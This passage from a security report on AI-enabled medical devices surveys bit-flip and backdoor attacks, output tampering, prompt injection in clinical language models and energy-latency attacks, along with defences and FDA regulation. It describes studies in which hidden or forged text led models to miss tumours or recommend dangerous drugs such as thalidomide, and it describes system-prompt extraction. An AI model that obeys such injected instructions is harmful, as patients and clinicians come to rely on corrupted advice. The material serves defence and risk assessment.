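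Some of the 11 cases are more convincing than others. For two of the diabetes products, the cited weakness is in Android, so almost any medical app on an Android phone would also qualify. Attackers can exploit some of the other weaknesses, such as the one in the heart monitors, only at close range. Elnawawy and colleagues describe a stronger case in an earlier survey by the same group. A product that detects diabetic eye disease takes its images from a retinal camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, which has known flaws. The manufacturer had assessed the security of its own software but not of the camera.

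*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates much of this kind of review. The tool lists the technologies mentioned in a device's documentation and looks up the ten most recent entries for each in a public register of software flaws. A language model then picks out the flaws that could let someone alter the device's input and writes an attack scenario for each.

The researchers ran the tool on five FDA-cleared devices. It retrieved 165 flaws and flagged 57 as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those by hand. Fourteen of the 36 had no patch yet, including three rated severe or critical. All but one of the 36 dated from 2025, partly because the tool favors recent entries.

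Nobody carried out these attacks either. Two other language models judged whether the steps in each scenario made sense, and Hallajiyan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 95.3%. That average gives the five devices equal weight, although one accounted for 17 of the 36 scenarios and scored only 76.5%. About 32 of the 36 scenarios passed, or 89%. The tool is useful for showing a manufacturer where to look, and the researchers estimate that one device would have taken an analyst 5.5 hours, compared with about three minutes for the tool. It can't establish that a particular hospital is vulnerable, since the hospital may have patched the flaw or may use different equipment.

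### Changed parameters

An attacker can change the model itself instead of its input. *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, calls this direct runtime model poisoning. The simplest version requires only write access to the file that holds the model's parameters. An attacker who has taken over the host computer can replace that file with a different one.

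An attacker needs no prior access to a device to get it to download and install a malicious update. The attack works if the device doesn't check where updates come from, or if the attacker has broken into the manufacturer's update server. One malicious update could reach every device that runs the product.

An attacker who can't write to the file may still be able to change individual bits after the computer has loaded it into memory. Very few changes can be enough because of the way computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction:

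value = (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × (1 + m/1024)

Here s is the sign bit, e the exponent and m the fraction. Flipping a single bit in a parameter of about 0.05 has the following effects.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.05002 |
| Sign bit | −0.05 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 3,276 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the parameter by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Later layers of the network combine this huge number with their other values, and the information from the scan is lost. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) established that flips in the exponent, especially in its highest bit, cause this indiscriminate damage. Sign flips looked harmless in those experiments, but *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that a few of them can disrupt a network if the attacker picks parameters by their size instead of at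 random.

Many devices use quantised models, which store most parameters as 8-bit whole numbers to save memory. Flipping a single bit can't make such a number enormous, but flipping a few well-chosen bits can still sharply reduce the model's accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), flipping 13 of about 93.5 million bits cut an image classifier's accuracy from 69.5% to below 0.2%. The attacker needed white-box access and some test data to find those bits.

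### How an attacker flips bits

The best-known method is Rowhammer. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Each time a program reads from a row, neighbouring rows lose a little charge. The computer restores the charge many times a second, but a program that reads the same rows fast enough can flip a bit in a weak cell nearby before the charge is restored. The attacker's program reads only its own memory, so it needs no special privileges. However, it must run on the same machine as the model and get the operating system to put the model's parameters next to the rows it is reading.

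In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits on an Nvidia A6000, a graphics card, which is the type of processor that runs most large neural networks. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%. Each attempt hit a different parameter, and eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. The attack required the card's error correction to be off, and the same methods produced no flips on two other Nvidia cards.

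Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding recent test in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. They noticed that quantised models keep a few parameters at high precision, such as the biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. In many models the biases are 32-bit whole numbers, and flipping the second-highest bit of one changes it by 2³⁰, about a billion. A sum of a thousand products of two 8-bit numbers is at most about 16 million, so the damaged bias far outweighs whatever the layer computed from the image.

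In one classifier, ResNet18, a single random bit flip in these high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit parameters typically had no effect. The attacker therefore needs to know only the model's structure and where the computer will place the biases in memory, not the parameter values or which particular bits to flip.

Abumandour and colleagues then ran the whole attack on a real server with standard protection against Rowhammer. They attacked six image and audio classifiers and four language models, and each model's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet50 fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, where guessing would give 11.2%. In separate tests, two defences designed for bit flips did little. One, which limits the range of values inside the network, made no difference to the six classifiers. The other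 raised the median number of flips needed to ruin ResNet18 from four to six.

None of these were medical models. To attack a medical device this way, an attacker would have to run a program on the patient's phone, the hospital's server or a cloud computer that the manufacturer shares with other customers. Someone who has full control of one of these machines can simply replace the model file, so Rowhammer matters mainly when an attacker can run a program but doesn't have permission to change the device's software.

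Physical fault injection causes similar errors with a brief change in voltage or a laser aimed at the chip. *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on planting backdoors with Rowhammer, cites laser experiments on a microcontroller, the kind of small processor found in many portable devices. The attacker must have physical possession of the device and usually has to open it, so an attack of this kind on a particular patient is unlikely.

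### Hidden triggers

If a model has dropped to guessing, a radiologist who reads the images would see nonsensical marks within a few cases, and the hospital would probably switch the software off. A backdoor is harder to find. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that flipping one bit in a full-precision model is enough to plant one.

*Hammering the Diagnosis* (Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar attack on models that classify photographs of skin lesions. Flipping 20 bits in the last layer of one model, MobileViT, reduced its accuracy on ordinary images from 91.73% to 86.83%. When the researchers added a small white square to the corner of each image, the altered model put about 82.5% of the images into the class they had chosen.

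There are reasons to doubt this result. The researchers seem to have set the bits in software rather than by hammering memory. They also chose the five affected parameters by position and likely influence, without tuning them to the white square, so it is unclear why the square became a trigger. Testing the unaltered model on the same marked images would show how many it already placed in that class. The attack would also be easy to notice on some other models. DeiT's accuracy, for example, fell from 91.28% to 10.31% without any trigger present.

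### Changed answers

A model's output is usually a small piece of data, such as a probability, a line in a report or the coordinates of a suspicious area. The workstation uses the coordinates to draw an overlay, a set of marks on top of the image. An attacker who controls the workstation or the link to it can move or delete a mark, or change a score of 0.91 to 0.09, without knowing anything about the model. Changing a field in a stored report may require only a staff member's account.

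OWASP puts tampering with a model's input or output logic under the same threat as changing its parameters, since both change how the system behaves. The cut-off for reporting disease is an example of output logic. If a device flags every scan that scores above 0.5, an attacker who raises the cut-off to 0.95 will suppress most of its warnings, while the model and its scores remain correct.

A radiologist can dismiss a false mark, but if an attacker deletes a real one, the result looks normal. A referring doctor who receives only the report cannot notice either change. Because the model is locked, investigators can rerun the original image through the same version and compare the result with the report, provided that someone suspects a problem and the original image is intact.

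### Signatures and hashes

A signature lets a device check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. The sender computes a hash of the data and signs it with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. A signature is stronger than a hash alone because an attacker who alters the data can also recompute the hash.

A CT scanner can sign each image as it creates it, and the diagnostic software can refuse images without a valid signature. This would have defeated the interception that Mirsky and colleagues demonstrated. A glucose monitor can protect its readings with a secret key that it shares with the app. It should also number the readings, or an attacker could record genuine high ones and replay them later. Like hashes, these checks don't help if the data is already false when the sensor signs it.

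Model files are easier to protect. Unlike an adaptive model, a locked model has one correct file hash for each version, so software can detect a change of even a single bit in the stored file. The manufacturer signs the hash, and the device checks it before installing an update and each time it loads the model. Secure boot protects the software that compares the hashes, which an attacker could otherwise replace. The processor verifies the first program that runs at start-up, and each program then verifies the next one. An attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can still get past these checks.

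Checking the stored model file doesn't detect a Rowhammer attack, which changes the model's parameters in memory and leaves the file untouched. The device can periodically recompute the hash of the parameters in memory, or run the model on a stored test image and check that the output hasn't changed. The test image would reveal that the model's accuracy had fallen to chance, but probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor.

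Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, which seems acceptable for a medical device. Error correction may not be a complete fix, since *BlockJack* (2026) cites a newer attack, GPUThor, on graphics cards that use it. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype that reports signs of Rowhammer to a remote checker while the computer runs, but its developers have tested it only in simulation.

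### Plausibility checks

Signatures can't stop someone who has stolen valid credentials. *Resilient Control Under Side-Channel Compromise for IoMT Devices* (Ohemeng and Sheldon, 2026) calls this the verified attacker problem. In the paper's simulation, such an attacker orders a pacemaker to run at 300 beats per minute, and the device accepts the order because the signature is genuine. A safety filter between the controller and the heart then reduces the rate to 140.

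The filter solves an optimisation problem at every step, but with the values Ohemeng and Sheldon chose, the patient's current heart rate cancels out and the result is a fixed limit of 140 beats per minute. A manufacturer could get the same protection from one line of code. The limit would prevent the most dangerous commands but would still let an attacker pace a sleeping patient at 140.

Comparing a reading with a second measurement can catch false values within normal limits. In the glucose study, the attacker could rewrite the monitor's readings but not the finger-prick results, so an app that asked for a finger-prick test before recommending an unusually large dose would have exposed the mismatch. An app can also check how quickly the readings change. Glucose doesn't normally rise from 70 to 180 mg/dL in five minutes, for example, but an attacker could avoid this check by raising the readings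 gradually. The finger-prick test would still work in that case, though it requires more effort from the patient, as long as the result reaches the app by a route the attacker doesn't control.

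## Prompt injection in devices that contain a language model

An attacker can use prompt injection to plant an instruction in a referral letter that a language model will read. The attacker doesn't need the model's parameters or access to the computer that runs it, and the instruction can be an ordinary sentence. A valid signature shows that the letter came from the right clinic and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show what the model will do after reading it.

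### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. When a receptionist types a surname into a booking system, a properly written program stores it as text and never runs it as a command, even if it looks like one.

A language model doesn't have this separation. The device's software joins the manufacturer's standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), t₁ to tₙ. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token:

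p(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ; θ)

Every token in the sequence can influence the result, and the same parameters θ process all of them. The software usually adds markers to show where the manufacturer's instructions end and a document begins, and developers train models to give the manufacturer's instructions priority. However, the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency that the model learned from examples, not a rule that the calculation enforces.

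A model also can't disregard every instruction in a document. Referral letters contain many legitimate ones, such as a request to repeat a scan in three months, and a useful summary has to include them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that vulnerability to prompt injection is probably fundamental to language models and hard to fix, because a model that follows the altered text is doing what its developers trained it to do.

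### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page, an email or an imported clinical note. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, distinguish both from jailbreaking, in which a user gets around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a dangerous question as fiction.

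A patient who manipulates their own chatbot mostly endangers themselves, unless the chatbot can access other people's records. Indirect injection is the greater worry in a hospital, because the person relying on the answer has done nothing unusual and has no reason to doubt it.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise each patient's history before an appointment. Someone who can edit a referral letter adds a sentence telling the model to leave out a finding, and hides it in white text on a white page. The letter arrives from a real clinic through the usual channel. The hospital's software extracts the text and discards the formatting, so nothing distinguishes the hidden sentence from the rest. When a doctor asks for a summary weeks later, the software retrieves the letter because it concerns the right patient and pastes it into the prompt. The model then writes a fluent summary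 that omits the finding. If the doctor opens the original letter, they will not see the added sentence.

The attack fails if the text extraction drops the sentence, the search chooses other documents, or the model ignores the instruction. But the attacker doesn't have to be present at any of these steps, and an instruction in a stored record can take effect whenever anyone's question retrieves that record.

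Images can also carry injected prompts. Scans often have text in the margins, such as the patient's name and the scanner settings, and a vision-language model reads any text it can detect. An attacker can add a sentence there in near-black letters on the black background. Clusmann and colleagues note that hospitals routinely receive images from outside radiologists on unprotected discs or through servers with varying protection.

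### Missed cancers in the oncology study

Clusmann and colleagues tested injections on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used three images of each type: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, endoscopy pictures, photographs of melanomas, and stained tissue. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template, and added an instruction meant to make it ignore the tumour. They put this instruction in the text of the request, in the image, or in an earlier image in the same conversation. In images, the words were clearly visible, almost the same shade as the background, or tiny.

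The paper reports 594 attacks on four models. The study excluded a fifth, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards stopped it from interpreting radiology images. A physician judged whether each answer had missed the lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

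These models date from 2024, and the first column shows that they were unfit to diagnose cancer even without an attacker. Every image contained a tumour, so the study can't show how often the models would report a tumour in a healthy patient. Still, the increase is large for all four models, and the attack took far less work than the evasion attacks described earlier because it needed no gradients, surrogate models or long series of queries. Nearly the same instruction worked on models from three companies.

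Faint text worked about as well as clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well against the Claude models. Claude 3 missed 14% of lesions when the text was faint, compared with 69% when it was clear. Since 14% is below Claude 3's miss rate with no injection, the model probably couldn't read most of the faint text. If so, a newer model that reads images better could be easier to attack, unless its developers have also made it better at ignoring injected instructions.

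The attacks worked on every type of image, raising the share of missed lesions by 32 (ultrasound and endoscopy) to 61 percentage points (stained tissue). With three images of each type, most of these differences could be due to chance. An instruction in an earlier image did less harm than one in the current image or request.

As with evasion, a radiologist can still see the tumour on the scan, so the danger is greatest when the model's description determines who looks at the scan and how soon.

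### Unsafe advice in the chatbot study

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied treatment recommendations in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. They wrote 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a chatbot. They ran each scenario three times with an injection and three times without on each of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), which produced 108 conversations with an injection and 108 without.

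The researchers inserted the injection at the third turn, when the patient asked for treatment, and examined the recommendation at the fourth. The chatbots gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 injected conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The GPT and Gemini models gave it in every injected conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36.

The 102 failures vary widely in seriousness. In five of the 12 scenarios, the unsafe advice was to take red ginseng, which mainly does harm by delaying proper treatment, although the researchers rated it as more dangerous for patients with cancer or bleeding. All 45 of those attacks worked. The other seven scenarios involved opioids for complaints such as a cough or a headache, a dangerous drug combination, and drugs that harm a fetus. In those, 57 of 63 attacks worked, or about 90%. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to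 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea, while the other two models recommended it in all six of their conversations. No model resisted every attack in any other scenario.

Lee and colleagues adapted the wording of some injections to the patient's situation. To elicit the most dangerous recommendations, they mostly supplied false evidence, such as invented meta-analyses or guideline excerpts attributed to reputable sources. False evidence is harder to defend against than a hidden command, because a model that never followed instructions in documents could still rely on a forged guideline, just as the glucose model in the previous section relied on forged readings.

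At the fifth turn the patient asked whether the treatment was safe. The unsafe recommendation persisted at the sixth turn in 75 of the 108 conversations. The injection does not explain all of these cases, because the chatbots also ended up repeating mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of the 36 control conversations about opioids.

In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, five times each. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In the remaining run, Claude reflected the injected content and then corrected itself. None of the 15 control runs produced unsafe advice. The test shows that these models could fail badly, but five runs per model are too few to measure how often. An attack that works 60% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time.

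### How far the two studies apply to devices

Both studies tested general-purpose chatbots. None was an authorised medical device or had the input checks, dose limits or clinical review that a manufacturer might add. Developers have since replaced all of the models with newer versions, so the percentages don't describe current models.

In the chatbot study's main test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the message before it reached the model. An attacker who can do this may also be able to change the answer on the screen, which is simpler and doesn't depend on whether the model follows injected instructions. Lee and colleagues argue that the same instructions could arrive through retrieved documents, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. Prompt injection gives an attacker a new capability mainly when they can supply a document or image but can't access the user's device.

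### Leaks, refusals and actions

Unsafe advice is a breach of integrity, but an injection can also violate the other two security goals. Confidentiality is at risk whenever the model can read something that the attacker can't. In a direct injection, the attacker can ask a poorly secured chatbot for other patients' diagnoses and read them in its reply. In an indirect injection, the reply goes to the doctor, so the attacker needs another way to get the data out, such as the model's ability to send messages or open web addresses. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions on web pages extracted users' earlier conversations with a chatbot.

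The manufacturer's standing instructions can also leak. In another study that Goh and colleagues cite, an attack spread over several turns raised the average success rate for extracting them from 17.7% to 86.2% across ten models. Manufacturers therefore shouldn't put passwords or patient data in these instructions. An attacker who knows the instructions can also write an injection that fits them.

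An attacker can reduce availability by injecting a sentence that tells the model to refuse to summarise a record, or to produce an extremely long answer (covered in the next section). A defence against injection can also reduce availability. If the software blocks every document that looks like an injection, an attacker can keep a genuine letter out of the summary by adding suspicious wording to it.

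Prompt injection can do more damage when the model can call tools. The model writes a request that names a function, such as one that updates a medication list, and the surrounding software runs that function. The software receives only the request, which doesn't show whether it originated with the doctor or with a sentence in a letter. The software also typically runs with the doctor's permissions, so a letter can trigger actions that its author has no permission to take.

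A model that only writes text can't hurt anyone until a person acts on what it wrote. If a model can also edit the patient's record directly, it can add a false entry without a person acting first, and the entry remains after the conversation ends. The next doctor will read it as part of the patient's history, and so will any other model that uses the record. The entry could also contain a copy of the injected instruction, which would then reach those models.

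### Defences and their failure rates

Clusmann and colleagues tried two simple defences, separately and together. One added a sentence to the request reminding the model to behave ethically. The other had a second copy of the model check the image for malicious content and then confirm or correct the first copy's answer. Neither helped Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical reminder reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%. The second defence's weakness is unsurprising, since the second copy had the same vulnerability as the first.

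Other defences try to separate outside text from instructions. The software can mark or encode the outside text so that the model is more likely to recognise it as data, and developers can train the model to treat the two differently. These measures make failures rarer but don't rule them out. A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the outside documents but can't call any tools. It passes on only specific items, such as a date or a blood pressure, after ordinary software has checked their format. The second model can call tools but never receives the original text. An attacker can still falsify an item, but can't easily pass a command through a field that accepts only a number.

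Filters check text for injections before it reaches the model. They can recognise known wording, but an attacker can rephrase it, switch languages or, as Goh and colleagues note for content safeguards, replace letters with similar-looking ones from another alphabet. A text filter also misses words in an image unless the software extracts them first. Repeated attempts can get past even a good filter. If it stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

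Filtering the output is also difficult. Lee and colleagues found that the manipulated recommendations were hard to distinguish from the model's normal advice. A rule-based check could still catch the worst ones, though it would probably miss the ginseng recommendation. For example, software that knows a patient is pregnant can block thalidomide regardless of how convincing the argument for it is.

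A fixed output format limits what an injection can achieve. A triage model that can output only "urgent" or "routine" can't reproduce another patient's record or recommend a drug, but an injection can still make it output the wrong label. In the oncology study, the models had to fill in a structured template, and the attackers still got a false entry into it.

Limited permissions are more dependable because they hold even when the model has followed the attacker's instruction. A model that can open only the current patient's record can't disclose anyone else's. Goh and colleagues recommend giving a model only the access its task requires, keeping each user's conversation history separate, and having software check every tool request against a list of permitted actions. They also want a clinician to approve important changes. In their example, a discharge assistant may draft medication changes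 but can't update the medication list until a clinician agrees. They recommend verifying users' identities too, though this does little against an indirect injection, where the user is a genuine doctor.

Goh and colleagues give no failure rates for this set of defences, and the human step is the hardest to quantify. A clinician who approves 50 correct drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. Approval also depends on accurate information, and if the clinician checks the draft against a summary by the same model, the injection may have altered both.

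### Authorised devices in late 2026

As of September 2026, the FDA counted no authorised device that uses generative AI, but UpDoc, an app that guides adults with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin, may be an exception. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reports that the company behind it calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

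The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. It describes a "Conversation Service", a treatment plan set up by the patient's clinician, and insulin instructions that the software computes from that plan. The pre-approved plan for future changes requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic. The number of authorised devices with a generative language model is therefore zero according to the FDA and one according to the manufacturer. The FDA may count a device as generative only if the AI performs the medical function itself, which would explain the discrepancy, but it hasn't said so in these documents.

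Keeping the dose calculation outside the language model is a sensible defence, since no wording in a conversation can change a fixed formula. However, a language model that passes readings to the formula could still pass on a wrong number, and one that explains the result could misstate it. A manufacturer can avoid both problems by having the patient confirm each reading on the screen and displaying the dose directly from the formula.

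Generative products can also reach patients without authorisation. MedTech Dive describes an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket requirements. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. The glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

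More products are in development. The FDA has given several generative tools breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up development and review. These tools interpret X-rays, draft radiology reports or analyse pathology images. The press release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another designation in late November, for report-drafting software. Breakthrough designation does not permit a company to sell its product.

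### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, asks for comments and sets no requirements. It proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. This approach suits prompt injection well because the same injected sentence does more damage when the software acts more independently.

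According to Innolitics, the paper proposes ten areas of testing before a device goes on sale. One covers whether the device stays within its intended role, and explicitly includes prompt injection. A device would also fail this test if it refused too many legitimate requests, which should discourage manufacturers from relying on crude filters. Another area covers devices that call tools, including whether they have human checkpoints before irreversible actions. The tests would apply to the finished device as configured for patients, not to the underlying model alone.

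That would partly address a complaint from Lee and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that American and European rules didn't require testing against deliberate attacks. How much it helps will depend on the tests. A fixed set of known injections would mostly show whether the manufacturer had seen them before, so testers would also need to devise new ones for each device.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is good at finding a gradual decline that affects many patients, but much worse at finding an injection aimed at one person. If clinicians review a random 1% of a device's answers, they have a 1% chance of seeing a single manipulated answer.

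If another company updates the underlying model, a defence that worked when the manufacturer tested it could weaken. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, through contracts or technical controls. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files about their models, which device manufacturers could cite in their applications.

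The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the regulatory affairs society RAPS reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The law firm Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The main guidance took several years to appear after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI, and in the meantime the agency made policy through its decisions on individual devices.

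## Energy-latency attacks and other ways to make the model late or unavailable

A device can reach the right diagnosis too late to help the patient. An energy-latency attack uses crafted inputs, called sponge examples, to cause such delays or drain a battery. The attack works well only if the amount of computation depends on the input, and in many medical image classifiers it hardly does. An attacker can also flood the computers the model depends on with traffic, encrypt them or disconnect them, and such outages have already disrupted patients' treatment.

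### How an input can increase computation

Language models are the most vulnerable to this attack. The software first splits text into tokens, and an unfamiliar word takes several. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rare 16-letter word that takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter. Longer outputs add even more computation, because the model has to run once for every token it writes. It stops when it generates an end marker, so attackers look for inputs that make this marker unlikely.

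Some image networks have several output points and save computation by stopping at the first one where the model is confident enough. An attacker can perturb the image, much as in an evasion attack, so that the model is too uncertain to stop early and runs every layer, though its final answer can still be correct.

Detectors, which draw boxes around suspicious areas, are vulnerable when they remove duplicate boxes. A detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them in pairs to find the duplicates. If no boxes overlap, it removes none, and n boxes need n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000. The attacker therefore tries to make it detect thousands of small, separate objects.

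The last method depends on the hardware. Many networks replace every negative intermediate result with zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can search for an input that leaves fewer zeros to skip.

As Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues explain in *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of the field, the maximum possible damage differs greatly between designs.

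| Design | What the attacker increases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes text | Tokens read and written | The length limit, if the manufacturer sets one |
| Detector | Boxes to compare | The largest number of boxes the software accepts |
| Early-exit network | Layers used | All the layers |
| Fixed-size image classifier | Non-zero intermediate results | The energy used when the chip skips nothing |

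### The first experiments, and why image classifiers resist

To make their sponge examples, Shumailov and colleagues started with random inputs, kept the tenth that used the most energy or time, combined and altered those, and repeated the process. Sponge texts of only 15 characters increased the energy that four translation models used on a graphics card by a factor of 4 to 31. On two tasks that only required classifying a sentence, energy use at most roughly doubled, even with 50 characters.

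The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service without any knowledge of its model. Texts of 50 characters raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, partly because their translations ran to thousands of characters. The researchers told Microsoft about the problem, so the result is weak evidence of how the service behaves today.

Against image classifiers, the same methods increased energy use by only 1% to 3%, even on a simulated chip that skips zeros. Software normally crops or rescales every image to one size, so the number of multiplications is fixed. Removing zeros can also add only a little energy use. For the classifier ResNet-50, an ordinary image already used 84% of the energy the chip would need if it skipped nothing, so even a perfect attack could add only about 19% (1/0.84 ≈ 1.19). The best attack added 2.6%.

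Brachemi Meftah and colleagues repeated several attacks on two classifiers and got similarly small effects. The inputs that made ResNet-18 use the most energy were images of almost uniform colour, which raised its energy use by about 3% on one dataset. Such images would be unlikely to pass for chest X-rays. Some inputs intended as sponge examples used less energy than ordinary images.

Researchers are still looking for model designs that are more vulnerable to energy-latency attacks. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tests sponge examples on spiking neural networks, which save power by computing mainly when a unit sends a pulse. These attacks can also raise energy use only up to a limit, because the network has a fixed number of units.

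### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) exploited this with an indirect prompt injection. They put a long but harmless-looking puzzle, and a reason to solve it, in a document the model would read. The model worked through the puzzle and then answered the user's question correctly, without mentioning the puzzle.

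The number of reasoning tokens rose 13-fold and 46-fold on two sets of factual questions, and 12-fold on a set of longer reasoning problems. Adding distracting details to images raised it at most 2.7-fold. In one example, the reasoning grew from 384 tokens to 10,624. At 100 tokens per second, that reasoning would take about 106 seconds instead of 4.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7, which their developers have since replaced, and the questions weren't medical. However, a hospital that uses a reasoning model to summarise referral letters gives an attacker the same opportunity. Because the answer is still correct, a doctor would have no reason to think the delay was anything more than a slow computer.

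Reasoning models can also reason for too long without an attacker. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a model given a question with missing information often notices the gap early, then speculates at length about what the user meant. A referral letter that leaves out a test result might have the same effect, so manufacturers need to limit the length of reasoning anyway.

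### Attacks planted during training

Battery-powered wearables seem a natural target for energy attacks. Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025), in *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, studied models that recognise a person's activity from motion sensors. Their attacker acts during training, by changing the training loss:

L_sponge = L − λE

L is the ordinary loss, E is roughly the number of non-zero intermediate results, and λ sets how strongly training favours wasted energy. The trained model uses more energy on every input, including ordinary ones.

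The attacker in this study has no access to the model in service, so the attack doesn't threaten a model that the manufacturer has already locked. But if the attack happened before release, locking would preserve its effect, just as it would preserve a backdoor.

The evidence is also weak. Hasan and colleagues measured energy on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a wearable, and some readings came out near zero because their measuring tool wasn't precise enough. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, accuracy fell enough that a manufacturer might have noticed. As a defence, they removed 10% of the network's units, which cut energy use and delay with little change in accuracy. This also made unattacked models more efficient, so a manufacturer could do it without knowing whether an attack had taken place.

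Cinà, Demontis and colleagues reported in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) that an attack of this type could almost cancel the benefit of energy-saving chips. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tested the attack and found that it added at most 2 millijoules per image to models that normally used about 50 or 82. They also describe SkipSponge, a method that edits the parameters of a finished model. An attacker who could write to a device's model file might use SkipSponge while the device is in service, but checking the file's hash would reveal the change.

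Small increases in the energy used for inference have little effect on battery life. Suppose a wearable lasts seven days and spends 5% of its energy on inference. Using 3% more energy for inference would shorten its battery life by about 15 minutes. A 30-fold increase would drain the battery in less than three days, but the experiments found increases of that size in language models, not in small sensor models.

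### What a few slow scans do to a queue

A delay spreads when patients share a computer. Imagine a hospital server that receives scans at random, one every 10 seconds on average, and needs 4 seconds for each. It is busy 40% of the time. The Pollaczek-Khinchine formula gives the mean wait before processing starts:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

Here λ is the arrival rate (0.1 scans per second), S is the processing time, E[S²] is the average of S², and ρ is the load, the fraction of time the server is busy. When every scan takes 4 seconds, W = 0.1 × 16 / (2 × 0.6), or about 1.3 seconds.

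If an attacker makes a tenth of the scans take 60 seconds, the average processing time becomes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6 seconds, so the load rises to 96%. The average squared processing time becomes 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 3,600 = 374.4. The mean wait is then 0.1 × 374.4 / (2 × 0.04) = 468 seconds, or about 8 minutes.

Patients whose scans the attacker did not alter wait as long as the others. If the share of slow scans rose slightly, to about 11%, scans would arrive faster than the server could process them, and the queue would grow for as long as the attack lasted.

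The calculation assumes a single server that takes scans in order of arrival, and it gives the average wait once the queue has settled. Settling would take hours at this load, so a short attack would cause shorter waits. The 60 seconds would also require a model whose running time can grow that much, such as a language model that drafts reports or a detector with no limit on the number of boxes. For a fixed-size classifier, making a tenth of the scans take 3% longer would add about a hundredth of a second to the mean wait.

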